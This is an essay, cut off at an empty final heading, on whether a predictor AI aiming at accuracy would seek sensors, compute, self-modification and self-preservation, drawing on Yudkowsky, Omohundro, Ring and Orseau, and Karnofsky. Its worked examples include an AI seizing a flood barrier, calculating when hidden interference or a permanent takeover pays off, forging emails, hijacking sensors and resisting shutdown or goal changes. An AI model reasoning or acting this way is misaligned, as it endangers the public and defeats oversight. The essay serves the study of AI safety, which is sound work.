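# Supergoals and subgoals in an AI built to predict: why it might act in the world, and whether an outside procedure can control it

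## Supergoals, subgoals and what it means to aim at accurate prediction

A predictor is an AI system, or part of one, that outputs a forecast or a probability. Examples include a weather model and a program that estimates how likely a borrower is to default. AI safety researchers disagree about what a very capable predictor would do if accuracy were its highest aim. Some expect it to gather data, obtain computers and rewrite its own code, because each of these could improve its forecasts. Others answer that a forecast is the result of a calculation, and that a calculation has no aims.

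A coastal city might use an AI to forecast, each evening, the probability of rain the next day. The system draws on a few dozen weather stations on land, and its code is so slow that it has to leave out the last readings of the afternoon. A thermometer on an offshore buoy would improve the forecasts, and so would faster code. Buying the buoy and rewriting the code are both non-predictive actions, meaning things a predictor might do other than state a forecast. We would expect the city's engineers to take such steps. The open question is whether the forecasting system would take them by itself once it could, and whether the engineers, or a separate program of theirs, could keep making those decisions for it.

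### Where a subgoal gets its value

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length design for an AI that would reliably benefit people, Yudkowsky (2001) distinguished supergoals from subgoals. A system wants a supergoal for its own sake, and wants a subgoal only because it predicts that the subgoal will lead to some parent goal. Yudkowsky's example is a commuter who opens the car door to get into the car, gets in to drive to work, and drives to work to do a job that brings in money. If the car keys went missing, the commuter would take the train instead, because driving was only a way to get to work. Here, a system "wants" something if it picks actions by how far it expects them to bring that thing about, whether or not it has feelings.

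If the rain forecaster's supergoal is accurate forecasts, then the thermometer on the buoy is a subgoal, desirable only because of the prediction that its readings of the sea temperature will improve the forecasts. Suppose a satellite starts to deliver the same temperatures for the whole bay every ten minutes. That prediction no longer holds, so the thermometer immediately stops being desirable, even though it works as well as before and the supergoal has not changed.

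In Yudkowsky's numerical example of this inheritance, taking some action is worth 14.81 more to the system than not taking it. An event with an 83 per cent chance of leading to that action inherits 83 per cent of that advantage, or 12.29. If the action's advantage later drops to 10.06, the event's desirability drops to 8.35 without any separate decision about the event. Value usually passes down a whole chain of such links, though Yudkowsky notes exceptions. More thermometers normally mean more readings, and more readings normally mean better forecasts, but a second thermometer right beside the first adds readings while hardly improving the forecasts. A competent planner would see this and not want the second thermometer.

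In the simplest case, which Yudkowsky calls a cleanly causal goal system, subgoals are just beliefs about which events lead to which. They save work, but with enough computing power the system could drop them and judge every possible action directly by its expected effect on the supergoal. Because subgoals depend on what the system believes, nobody can infer them from the supergoal alone. A forecaster that believed the phases of the moon govern rainfall would want an almanac as much as a better-informed one wants a buoy.

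The supergoal in Yudkowsky's design was Friendliness, his name for behaviour that benefits humans and does not harm them. He made self-improvement a subgoal because he reasoned that a more capable Friendly AI would do more good. An AI with accurate prediction as its supergoal would still have self-improvement as a subgoal, since becoming more capable would improve its predictions.

Most writers now call supergoals "terminal goals" and subgoals "instrumental goals". *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) summarises theoretical arguments that a sufficiently capable goal-directed system will tend to acquire instrumental goals such as self-preservation and power-seeking, whatever its terminal goal is, because they help achieve almost any goal.

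### What an accuracy score rewards

An accuracy score measures how closely forecasts match outcomes. For a yes-or-no event, the usual choice is the Brier loss, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed a score of this kind in 1950. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. If q is the forecast probability of rain, and the outcome is 1 for a wet day and 0 for a dry one, the loss is (1 − q)² when it rains and q² when it stays dry. A forecast of 0.7 has a loss of 0.09 on a wet day and 0.49 on a dry one.

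Now let p be the true chance of rain on days that look, to the forecaster, like this one. The expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The term (q − p)² penalises any forecast q other than p, and is zero when q = p. A forecaster is calibrated if rain falls on 70 per cent of the days for which it says 0.7, and likewise for every other probability it states. The expected loss for a calibrated forecast of p is therefore p(1 − p), or 0.21 when p is 0.7. If the forecaster had said 0.6 on those days, its average loss would have been 0.22. Moving a forecast away from p never reduces the expected loss, provided that the forecast doesn't influence the weather.

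Calibration alone is easy to achieve, though. Suppose rain falls on half of all days. A forecaster with no instruments can say 0.5 every evening and be perfectly calibrated, with an expected loss of 0.25, the largest value that p(1 − p) can take. Now suppose the thermometer on the buoy sorts the days into two equal groups, with rain on 90 per cent of days in one and 10 per cent in the other. The forecaster says 0.9 or 0.1, is still calibrated, and has an expected loss of 0.09. The thermometer is therefore worth 0.16 per forecast, the reduction in expected loss. By Yudkowsky's rule of inheritance, ordering a thermometer that has an 83 per cent chance of arriving in working condition is worth about 0.13. If the satellite already sorts the days the same way, the thermometer is worth nothing.

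The loss can also be reduced in less welcome ways. A machine that could seed the clouds and make it rain every day would bring p to 1 and the loss to zero. A forecaster free to choose its own questions could pick a desert where rain falls on 2 per cent of days, say 0.02 every evening, and have an expected loss just under 0.02 without any skill. The Brier loss measures the gap between forecast and outcome, regardless of how that gap became small. This is harmless as long as nothing in the system searches for ways to shrink the gap.

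### Three meanings of "built to maximise accuracy"

When people say a system is "built to maximise accuracy", they may mean that its designers chose the algorithm for its accuracy, that its training procedure scored it on accuracy, or that the running system ranks its own plans by accuracy.

Designers apply the standard of accuracy before the system runs. The city's engineers might test ten forecasting programs on the last twenty years of weather, compute each program's average Brier loss, and install the one with the lowest. They would choose it for its accuracy, but the program itself may consist of equations for pressure and humidity, with no line that refers to accuracy. Similarly, a thermometer doesn't aim to be accurate just because its maker chose the glass with accuracy in mind.

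Training uses a score to change the forecaster itself. A procedure runs a neural network, in effect a formula with many adjustable numbers, on one past day after another. It computes the loss of each forecast and shifts the numbers a little in the direction that would have lowered it. After enough rounds the network forecasts well, and the score has influenced every one of those numbers. But the network does not necessarily represent the score or use it to compare anything.

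Yudkowsky tells a story about evolution that also applies here, although he uses it for another purpose. A mutation makes the membrane of a one-celled blob jerk rhythmically, so the blob moves, meets more food than its neighbours and leaves more descendants. Selection favours the swimming because it brings food, but the blob cannot steer or stop, and it swims away from food as readily as towards it. Yudkowsky concludes that its swimming is not goal-oriented. Similarly, training can favour a trait that improves a network's score without giving the network the aim of scoring well.

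Training can also produce goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified. Bengio and colleagues warn of this risk in procedures that optimise for downstream outcomes. A training score that looks harmless may be a poor guide to how the system behaves afterwards. The post *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, which its author labels brainstorming, imagines that someone trains a system to fill in hidden parts of a data file and then connects it to an interactive setting. The post argues that if the system includes those interactions in its model of the world, it can start to give manipulative answers instead of pure predictions.

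The system ranks plans while it runs. It might consider forecasting from the readings it has, waiting an hour for more, ordering the buoy, renting a thousand processors or replacing part of its own code, and then take whichever option it expects to give the lowest loss. Yudkowsky calls this goal-oriented cognition. A mind represents both the actual state and the state it wants, and chooses actions it predicts will lead to the desired state. The terms "supergoal" and "subgoal" apply fully only to a system that works this way.

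From the outside, it can be hard to tell such a system from a simpler one. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that encounters the number 62 and adds 5. It may add 5 to everything, but if it then adds 4 to 63 and 2 to 65, the better guess is that it is aiming for 67. Similarly, a forecaster that orders a buoy may be following a line of code that an engineer wrote. If it also switches to satellite data when the buoy sinks, and asks airlines for their readings when the satellite fails, it looks much more like a planner.

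Even a planner needs a more specific instruction than "be accurate", because the instruction must specify which forecasts count. A buoy that arrives in March has no value if the planner ranks plans only by the loss on tonight's forecast, but the buoy and many other actions may be well worthwhile if it ranks plans by total loss over twenty years.

Much of the dispute depends on what a writer means by aiming at accurate prediction. The inference that an AI will seek more sensors because it was built to maximise accuracy is fair if the system ranks plans by long-run accuracy and can consider adding sensors. The inference fails if engineers merely chose the program for its accuracy. For a network trained on an accuracy score, the inference also requires that such training tends to produce planners, which is open to argument and experiment. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), a charity evaluator and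 a programmer, ran into this ambiguity by email. Tallinn meant a question-answering AI with the implicit goal of maximising the probability that its answer is true, while Karnofsky meant a prediction algorithm that humans had devised and a computer merely executed.

The meanings can also overlap. Engineers who care only about accuracy may find that a program that plans its own observations predicts better than every program that doesn't, and install it for that reason.

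### Self-modification and decisions from outside

Self-modification is when a system changes its own code, its own parameters or the system that will replace it. The city's forecaster modifies itself if it rewrites the slow part of its program and starts running the new version. It also counts as self-modification if the forecaster leaves itself unchanged but designs next year's model. When the city's engineers retrain the forecaster every winter, that is maintenance. An intermediate case is when the forecaster proposes new code and the engineers read, test and install it. The humans still make that change, as long as they can judge what they are installing.

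Those engineers are an example of an external decision procedure, meaning people or a separate program that the predictor did not choose and that decide what to do with its output. A flood office that uses a rain forecast to decide whether to close the harbour barrier is another. *AI Safety* (2026) gives a software example based on a design called Scientist AI. One part of a system proposes to install a patch, the predictor estimates the likely consequences, and a deployment layer checks those estimates against preset safety thresholds before permitting the action. In Bengio and colleagues' more exact description, the layer compares the predicted odds of a specific harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it abstains. The system withholds the answer if the first odds exceed the second by more than a threshold on a logarithmic scale.

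People set the threshold in that arrangement, but the predictor estimates the harm. The outside procedure therefore relies on the predictor for information, even though its authority is separate. Self-modification complicates this, because a predictor that can rewrite code might be able to change only its own forecasting routine, or it might also be able to change the code that checks it.

There are three main views. The first is that a system aiming at accuracy will act in the world, because acquiring sensors and computing power and improving its code are subgoals of accurate forecasting. Karnofsky argued that prediction can be a plain calculation with no goal behind it, so a better predictor need not be more inclined to act than a better calculator. Bengio and colleagues hold that the training process decides which kind of predictor we get, and that a predictor is very unlikely to develop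 a preference for particular outcomes if it learns from a fixed record and is never rewarded for the effects of its predictions.

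## The case that a system aiming at accuracy will act in the world

The view that an accuracy-seeking AI will act in the world is strongest when the system ranks its own plans by expected accuracy while it runs. Suppose the city's rain forecaster does this, aiming for the best forecasts over the coming years, and its planner can consider any step its hardware and network connection allow.

### The subgoals of answering a question

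In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky argued against people who wanted to build an oracle, a superintelligent AI that would only answer questions. They often supposed that an oracle would need no goals, but he replied that it would need them to decide how to think. An oracle has to plan what to learn, condense its sensor data and pick a good answer from an enormous number of possible ones. It may also have to rewrite its own source code to become intelligent enough to do so. Very few of the possible arrangements of a computer's memory would achieve this, so some process has to steer the machine towards them. He concluded that a goal of answering questions must give rise to subgoals of choosing efficient methods, improving the code and acquiring the necessary information.

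Yudkowsky also had an explanation for why people miss this. If someone asks you the time and you say "7:30", you don't feel that you have pursued a goal, because you don't notice the effort behind the answer. You had to buy a watch and turn your head to look at it, a skill you learned by crawling around as a curious infant.

The watch example also shows a weakness in the argument. Most of the work behind the answer "7:30" was done before anyone asked the question. An oracle might likewise owe its skill to its engineers and training, and answer without searching for anything new. The argument is stronger when the oracle must do the steering itself, especially when it has to improve its own code. Even then, its subgoals might stay inside the computer. Deciding which calculation to run next is very different from ordering a buoy, and researchers disagree about whether one leads to the other.

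### Omohundro's drives

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) made a similar argument about almost any goal. He uses "drive" to mean a tendency that a sufficiently advanced AI will have unless something explicitly counteracts it. His example, described most fully in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. The robot has a reason to rewrite its code, because a better search algorithm would win it more games. It also has a reason to acquire more processors, and money for chess books and tutors, if necessary by breaking into computers and robbing banks. And it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it can't win games while unplugged.

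The case for self-improvement is easy to quantify for the city's forecaster. If rewriting its slow code lowered the loss by only 0.01 every night afterwards, the total loss over twenty years would fall by about 73. The work might leave the system unable to do better than a forecast of 0.5 for one month. That would raise its loss by 0.16 a night above the 0.09 it normally gets with the help of its buoy, or by less than 5 in all.

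Omohundro expects such a system to modify itself very carefully. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his talk on the paper, he pointed out that a change that subtly altered the system's goals would make it behave badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence. The system would therefore study its own design and make its goals explicit before changing anything. It would also have a reason to keep people from changing its goals. The chess robot would resist anyone who tried to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Similarly, a forecaster that cared only about rain would have a reason to resist engineers who wanted to add wind to its score.

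A chess robot uses information about the outside world only indirectly, but a forecaster needs it more than anything else. Omohundro lists better sensors among the ways an AI might get information, alongside trading, spying and breaking in. He also expects a rational system to balance its resources so that a little more of any one would help as much as a little more of any other. A forecaster that already has its buoy should therefore spend its next dollar on processors or memory rather than a second thermometer. The returns shrink as the forecasts get better, but a planner that counts only accuracy has no reason to stop while any improvement remains, and taking a hospital's processors doesn't lower its score.

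Whether the system protects itself depends on how its score treats forecasts it never makes. Like the chess robot, a forecaster that earns a point for each correct forecast has a reason to stay on, because it earns no more points once it is off. If the designers instead tell the planner to minimise its total Brier loss, its best plan is to get itself switched off, because it adds no more losses once it stops forecasting. If they tell it to minimise its average loss, it has a reason to quit after a lucky run. Designers would presumably notice a forecaster that kept shutting itself down, and would replace its score with one that rewarded staying on.

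### Measuring an event or fixing it

So far the forecaster has only tried to learn more about the world, but it could also change the world to make it easier to predict. Suppose the flood office will decide this evening whether to close the harbour barrier, and the city asks the forecaster for the probability that the barrier will be shut at midnight. The forecaster's current estimate is 0.5. It could report that immediately, or first read an upstream gauge, which would move the estimate to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. It could also take control of the barrier's motors over the network and close the barrier itself, which would work 99 times in 100.

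| Plan | Forecast | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| Answer now | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Read the gauge, then answer | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Close the barrier, then answer | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

Each figure comes from p(1 − p), the expected loss of a calibrated forecast. Closing the barrier ranks first, and the gauge would overtake it only if control of the barrier were less than 90 per cent reliable. Jamming the barrier open would serve the system equally well, since p(1 − p) has the same value at 0.01 as at 0.99. The system would do either without any hostility towards the ships outside the harbour or the people whose streets might flood. The formula leaves them out, and the system has no other goal to weigh against its supergoal.

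If the system forecasts 0.99 and the barrier closes, the forecast is both accurate and honest, so objecting that this is cheating doesn't help. In some cases the system wouldn't need access to the motors, because the flood office might act on the forecast.

A planner that looks further ahead might leave the barrier alone for a while. Suppose the engineers would switch the system off if they discovered what it had done, and each missing forecast counts as a loss of 0.25. With a year of nightly forecasts ahead, interfering for one night reduces the loss by 0.08 compared with reading the gauge. Discovery would add 0.16 to the loss on each of the 364 remaining nights, or about 58 in all. Interference therefore lowers the expected loss only if the chance of discovery is below about 1 in 730. But if the system could take over the barrier for good, it would get the same 0.08 reduction every night.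 Even if discovery meant a loss of 0.25 on every night of the year, a permanent takeover would lower the expected loss whenever the chance of discovery was below one in three. The same supergoal can lead a weak system to behave well and a strong one to take over, so the engineers can't infer much from a year without interference.

The designers could add a penalty for touching the barrier, and any penalty above 0.08 would make the gauge the highest-scoring option again. But the planner would still consider harmful actions the designers had not penalized, such as forging an email to persuade the flood office to close the barrier. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky describes a broader proposal, which is to assign infinite negative value to any effect on the world other than answers to the programmers. He objects that a computer can't think without physical effects, because electrons move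 through its transistors and its hard drive spins. Every plan would then have the same infinitely bad score, and the planner would have no basis for choosing among them. A workable penalty has to distinguish harmful effects from harmless ones, which means putting much of what people care about into the supergoal.

### Taking control of the sensor

Closing a barrier changes the event, but a system might also be able to change only the instrument that reports it. One example from an AI safety forum is a model scored on how accurately it predicts what a camera will show. The model would get the best possible score by taking over the camera's signal and supplying a blank image forever. Because somebody might repair the camera, a model that planned ahead would have a reason to kill everyone.

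Ring and Orseau built a formal model of this kind of behaviour in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They started from AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. The agent takes actions and receives observations. It doesn't know which world it is in, so it gives a prior weight to every computer program that could be generating its observations, and drops any program once it contradicts those observations. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected total utility over future steps.

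Ring and Orseau gave this agent four different utility functions. One makes it a prediction-seeking agent, which gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation and 0 otherwise. It always predicts the observation that its weights make most probable. It looks a fixed number of steps ahead and tries to maximise the number of correct predictions over those steps. If it looks 1,000 steps ahead and would predict correctly 70 per cent of the time without changing the world, leaving the world alone has an expected utility of 700. Anything that made every observation predictable would have a utility of 1,000.

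The "delusion box" sits between the world and the agent's sensors, and runs a program that converts each observation from the world into the one the agent receives. At first the program passes everything through unchanged. But the agent chooses the program as part of its action, so it can switch to one that produces, say, an endless row of zeros. Ring and Orseau argue that the prediction-seeking agent will do this.

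Their argument is based on counting mistakes. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining weight, so a predictor makes roughly −log₂ w mistakes before it identifies a world whose prior weight was w. For example, if the true world has a prior weight of one in a million, and all the worlds that contain a delusion box have a combined weight of one in a thousand, the agent needs about 20 mistakes to identify its exact world but only about 10 to conclude that it has a delusion box. It can then use the box to stop making mistakes, whereas continuing to study the real world would bring more.

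This is not a theorem. Ring and Orseau call their claims "statements" and support them with "arguments", giving proofs where they can. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, notes that the arguments are written formally but are not complete proofs. Ring and Orseau also assume that the agent has explored enough to be as confident as necessary that the box exists. No real computer could run the agent. The model is good evidence about which behaviour the utility function favours, but it provides little evidence about whether a practical system would find that behaviour.

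Hibbard's remedy is to define utility over the agent's model of the world instead of over its raw observations. Omohundro makes the same point about the chess robot in his talk. If its goal is to maximize the number in its win counter, it can increase the number without playing chess, but it can't do this if its goal is to win actual games. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) considers utility functions that also take the agent's own actions into account, which can remove the reward for tampering with the signal. These remedies would deal with the blank camera, but they wouldn't stop a forecaster from closing the harbour barrier, because closing it makes the forecast true in the world.

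### Seeking knowledge instead of correct predictions

In Ring and Orseau's analysis, the knowledge-seeking agent is the only one of their four agents that leaves the delusion box alone. Its utility is −ρ(h), where h is its actions and observations so far and ρ(h) is the total prior weight of the worlds still consistent with h. This utility counts only at a single point, a fixed number of steps ahead. To make ρ(h) small, the agent needs observations that rule out as many worlds as possible. If it programs the box to show endless zeros, seeing them can confirm that a delusion box exists, but not which of the many worlds with a delusion box is the real one. To find that out, the agent needs observations that the box hasn't altered.

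Seeking accurate predictions and seeking knowledge are different goals, even though knowledge usually improves predictions. The prediction-seeking agent does best when nothing surprises it, while the knowledge-seeking agent learns most when its expectations turn out wrong. An engineer who wanted good forecasts might therefore do better to build the knowledge-seeking agent. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, report that one version of the knowledge-seeking agent learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take.

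An agent that seeks unpredictable observations can get stuck in front of random noise. Tosses of a fair coin stay unpredictable however many the agent has watched, but once it knows the coin is fair, another toss teaches it nothing about the world. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, credits Orseau and colleagues with the solution, which is to reward information gain, the reduction in the agent's uncertainty about which world it is in. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, compares these agents in a small grid world with a source of noise next to the starting square. Two agents that sought unpredictability stopped exploring and watched the noise incessantly, while one that sought information gain ignored it and explored normally.

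The knowledge-seeking agent avoids deceiving itself, but it still has a reason to run experiments on every part of its surroundings, including the parts where people live. A version that valued only information would open the harbour barrier during a storm if that was its most informative option.

Ring and Orseau then made the agents vulnerable by moving each agent's code into the environment, which could then read and change it. For the prediction-seeking agent, they examined a special case with only two possible programs, the original and a "simpleton" that lets the true observations through. As long as the original program survives, the agent can use the box to make correct predictions forever. If the simpleton replaces it, the agent faces a complicated world and makes many mistakes. Its best policy is therefore close to that of an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code. But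 to avoid threats it has to look at the real world, which leads to prediction errors. Ring and Orseau call this a "cruel dilemma" and suspect that the agent may still favor the box.

The knowledge-seeking agent also has to guard its code, since it can't choose its actions intelligently once that code has been overwritten. Ring and Orseau expect this threat to make the agent more timid. They argue that it still won't act only to survive, because staying intact isn't enough to bring it new knowledge.

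### The dark room

Neuroscientists have debated a similar problem since Karl Friston proposed the free-energy principle, which holds that living things persist by keeping their surprise low. They can do this by improving their predictions or by acting to change what they perceive. Critics asked why animals don't just find a dark, quiet room and stay there. In *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (2012), Friston, Thornton and Clark discuss this objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

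The same question also raises a problem for part of the case for action. If a system that aims at accuracy seeks surroundings that are easy to predict, it may have no use for a buoy. A broken thermometer that reads 12 degrees every day might serve its aim better.

Friston replies that surprise depends on what the animal expects. In information theory, the surprise of a sensation is −log₂ of the probability that the animal's model assigns to it. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.01 to an hour of complete darkness and splits the rest equally among four kinds of daylight scene. An hour in the dark carries about 6.6 bits of surprise and an hour in daylight about 2, even though only the daylight varies, so the animal will leave the dark room. Friston adds that a dark room suits species that have evolved to live in caves.

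Thornton objected that the principle permits almost any behaviour unless someone specifies where the probabilities come from. He imagined four camera robots at a football ground that all minimise surprise but calculate probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears in the picture, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edge, and another does nothing. A third wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room, which matches its expectations about texture. The fourth recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston answered that selection, by evolution or by a designer, would leave only the robot with the lowest average surprise for its environment. Clark agreed that selection narrows the choice, but doubted that the principle could account for every important feature of a mind.

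The reply that appeals to prior expectations works for animals because evolution gave them bodies and expectations that a few days in the dark can't change. An animal that stayed until it had learned to expect darkness would starve. A forecasting program has no such protection unless its designers build it in. Suppose a program starts with even odds on darkness and updates by Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for learning from repeated observations. After n dark hours in a row, it puts the chance of another at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 98 hours that chance is 0.99, and the Brier loss for one more dark hour is 0.0001. If the program has to predict only what its own sensors will show, the dark room soon becomes the best place for it to be.

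Friston later gave a different answer in an interview quoted on the blog Slate Star Codex. He said the first thing we would do on entering a dark room is turn on the lights, because that resolves uncertainty. Resolving uncertainty is closer to the goal of Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent than to a bare accuracy score. His answer applies to an AI whose designers reward information gain, and to one that has to answer questions about the world outside the room, because light helps it answer them.

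Whether the city's forecaster would turn on the lights therefore depends on who chooses its questions. If the engineers always ask about tomorrow's rain, and measure it with an instrument the system can't reach, better sensors help the system and darkness doesn't. If the system can influence the questions, it has a reason to make them easy. Yudkowsky imagines an oracle that fills the universe with tiny users who ask tiny questions. So the dark-room problem weakens the prediction that accuracy-seeking systems will be curious, but it doesn't show that they will be passive, because a system has to find or build its dark room and then stop people from turning on the lights.

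The neuroscientific dispute has continued. *The Problems with Prediction* treats the dark room as a cluster of related problems, including whether the theory can explain exploration. Baltieri and Buckley (2019) returned to the dark room in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, and Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) replied to newer critics, Sun and Firestone, in *Controlled optimism*. The forum post *A case for LLMs as self predictors* applies the theory to language models, interpreting them as minimising prediction error and their outputs as actions that affect what they have to predict next. This interpretation doesn't establish that the models choose their outputs to make prediction easier.

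### What the case has to assume

*AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's paper, separates the claim that an AI could develop the drives he describes from the claim that it very likely would. It finds that the paper strongly supports the weaker claim, because each step from a simple goal to self-improvement and acquiring resources makes the AI better at achieving the goal. The stronger claim needs more assumptions, at least three for a predictor.

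The system must have a goal over future outcomes. Omohundro includes this in his definition of an intelligent system, which is one that tries to achieve a goal by taking the actions in the world most likely to achieve it. A program that puts pressure and humidity into an equation and prints the result doesn't meet that definition, however accurate it is. How far ahead the goal extends also matters. A planner whose goal covers only tonight's score has little reason to protect itself against being switched off tomorrow, but it still has a reason to close the barrier before midnight. A short horizon therefore removes some dangerous subgoals and leaves others.

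To protect or improve itself, the system also needs a model of the world that includes the system itself, which is a richer model than it needs to tamper with a sensor. AIXI lacks such a model because, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains, it treats the agent and the environment as two separate things that exchange actions and observations, like a player outside a video game. Such an agent can learn that a certain action makes its observations predictable, which is all it needs to use the delusion box. But it can't represent that it is a program on a particular machine, or that its forecasts will end if someone unplugs the machine. Ring and Orseau therefore had to move the agent's code into the environment before survival became an issue.

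Finally, the actions must be available to the planner. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that an algorithm's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers defined. With more computing power, a chess program will search through more chess moves. Robbing a bank is outside its search space, so the program never evaluates it. The argument is right about a program with a fixed list of moves, and it would also apply to a forecaster whose only options are the numbers from 0 to 1.

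Omohundro's chess robot isn't limited in that way. He argued in his talk that an intelligent system would treat a ban on changing its own code as one more problem to solve. It might build another program to do the work, or add a layer of software on top of its code and change that instead. Both workarounds require a planner that can write and run programs, and the designers of such a planner no longer have a list of its possible actions to review in advance. A forecaster that can write code to download satellite data may also be able to write code that operates the barrier.

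## The case that prediction can be a calculation with no goal behind it

Omohundro's definition of an AI includes goals that the system pursues by acting in the world. Karnofsky objected that this definition assumes the premise he disputed. In his view, a program could be far better than any person at predicting what would happen if someone closed the harbour barrier, and still only display its prediction.

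### A tool calculates and reports

Karnofsky raised the objection while evaluating the Singularity Institute, the research organisation where Yudkowsky worked, and published his critique as *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, conceded that the institute had not clearly answered the point about "tool" AI in writing.

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post that reprints this part of the critique, uses Google Maps as its example. The program scores several routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. You could fit a utility function to what Google Maps does, as you could to any behaviour, but the program doesn't try to increase any single quantity, so it has no reason to trick the driver.

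Karnofsky compared the instructions for an agent with those for a tool. An agent calculates which action would most increase some parameter, given the data it has, and carries it out. A tool makes the same calculation but summarises the result for a person, including the likely side effects and other actions that scored well. He thought programmers could almost always choose to build the tool, because modern software keeps the calculation separate from whatever happens next. He wrote that describing such a program as wanting something is a category error. If he is right, a tool has no supergoal of accurate prediction from which to derive subgoals.

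In their 2011 emails, Karnofsky and Tallinn agreed that a very powerful tool would be dangerous. Karnofsky worried most about a person using it to take control of the world.

Karnofsky used arithmetic to argue that such a program was possible. Computers overtook people at arithmetic almost overnight by following procedures that people already understood, without rewriting their own code. If people understood equally well how to turn data into predictions, they could program that procedure too. The computer would never need permission to change its code or to acquire "computronium" (matter converted into computing hardware). Tallinn replied that he hadn't considered this scenario. He wanted to know how powerful such a system could be, and whether it would be easier to build than one that improved itself.

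### The program, line by line

Karnofsky first sketched the tool in two lines of code. One passes some data and a hypothetical action to a prediction function, and the other prints the result. Five days later he sent Tallinn a longer version, which works like this:

1. `construct_utility_function` turns the user's request into a rule for scoring outcomes. Karnofsky assumed that it would understand what a speaker wants about as well as a person does.
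2. A loop goes through a list of possible actions, which doesn't change during the run.
3. For each action, `prediction_function` takes the action and a fixed store of data, larger than anyone could read, and returns the predicted outcome.
4. The scoring rule grades that outcome. If the grade beats the best so far, the program stores the action and its grade.
5. `report` displays the winning action, breaks it into parts, and shows what the program predicts at different times and under different assumptions.

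Suppose the flood office asks how to keep the streets dry without delaying ships more than necessary. The scoring rule gives 100 points for a dry night with no delays and deducts 80 for a flood. Leaving the barrier open brings a 40 per cent chance of a flood, so its expected score is 68. Closing at ten cuts that chance to 5 per cent but loses 10 points for delays, for an expected score of 86. Closing at six cuts it to 1 per cent but loses 30 points for delays, for an expected score of 69.2. The program reports "close at ten", along with these figures, and stops.

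The program maximises the flood office's score for its options. Accuracy appears nowhere in the code. The engineers presumably chose the prediction function because it was accurate, but the code doesn't compare ways of making it more accurate. If "buy a buoy" is on the list of actions, the program might recommend it to the office. Karnofsky made the same point about obtaining computronium, rewriting the program and building another AI, all of which the program could suggest but had no function to carry out.

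Tallinn came closer than Karnofsky to describing a supergoal of prediction, though neither used that name. His oracle implicitly maximises the probability that its answer is true. He added that nearly every AI contains parts with an explicit instruction to maximise something. He thought a safe system would need parts that stop at "good enough", as well as limited contact with its surroundings. As examples of non-predictive actions, he suggested that the oracle might turn the whole planet into computronium to work out an answer, or to test whether it was correct.

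Karnofsky replied that people from the Singularity Institute had often made this argument to him, and that it had never made sense except for a program specifically designed to rewrite its own code or collect its own data. That exception covers most of the systems Yudkowsky and Omohundro had in mind, so on this point the two sides disagree more about whether a powerful predictor has to be a planner than about what a planner would do.

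### What the prediction function hides

Karnofsky asked Tallinn which of the functions worried him. Tallinn chose `prediction_function`, the only one Karnofsky thought had to go beyond what people and computers could already do. They had agreed to discuss a system that could outperform the best human teams at every intellectual task. Tallinn argued that the prediction function therefore became "a rug" under which all potential problems could be swept. If predicting the effects of a new drug requires original chemistry, that chemistry has to happen inside the prediction function.

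Karnofsky answered that a computer comparing several courses of action must be able to estimate what each would lead to without performing any of them. People can do this, so their way of predicting is safe in that sense. He described the prediction function as a straightforward calculation, in which a formula turns digital representations of the action and the data into a prediction. Computers routinely evaluate complicated formulas, and he couldn't see how doing so here would involve interfering with the world.

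This is a good answer to the claim that a program must close the barrier to find out what closing it would do. But it doesn't explain how the program finds the formula, or what the program does when the formula is too weak to answer the question. Good predictions, such as weather forecasts, usually depend on observations as well as calculation.

Even a modest prediction function involves choices that the pseudocode leaves out. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* asked whether the function predicts what happens if people take an action or what happens if the program recommends it. They also asked whether the function should infer anything about the world from the fact that people took the action.

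Suppose storms come on 10 per cent of nights, and a city's flood office closes a storm barrier on 90 per cent of stormy nights and never on calm ones. On stormy nights the streets flood half the time with the barrier open and 10 per cent of the time with it closed. On calm nights they flood 1 per cent of the time. The records will show floods on 10 per cent of nights with the barrier closed and about 1.5 per cent of nights with it open. A function that takes its predictions straight from these records will recommend leaving the barrier open. To give good advice, it must separate the effect of closing the barrier from the reasons people had for closing it.

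The choice between "people do this" and "the program recommends this" also bears on whether the program is a mere calculation. To predict what happens if it recommends closing at ten, the program has to predict how people will react to its own report. If it compares possible reports this way, it is choosing what to tell people based on what each report will make them do.

Tallinn accepted that Karnofsky's tool was possible, "just like an asteroid strike is". He gave a probability of less than 10 per cent, and probably less than 1 per cent, to three claims all being true: that the first AI to match humans generally would be such a tool, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to create a different kind of AI. Karnofsky said these claims were close to his main intuitions but not exactly his position. Tallinn was therefore judging what people will build first, and his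 low figure does not settle whether a powerful predictor needs a goal.

### Yudkowsky's reply

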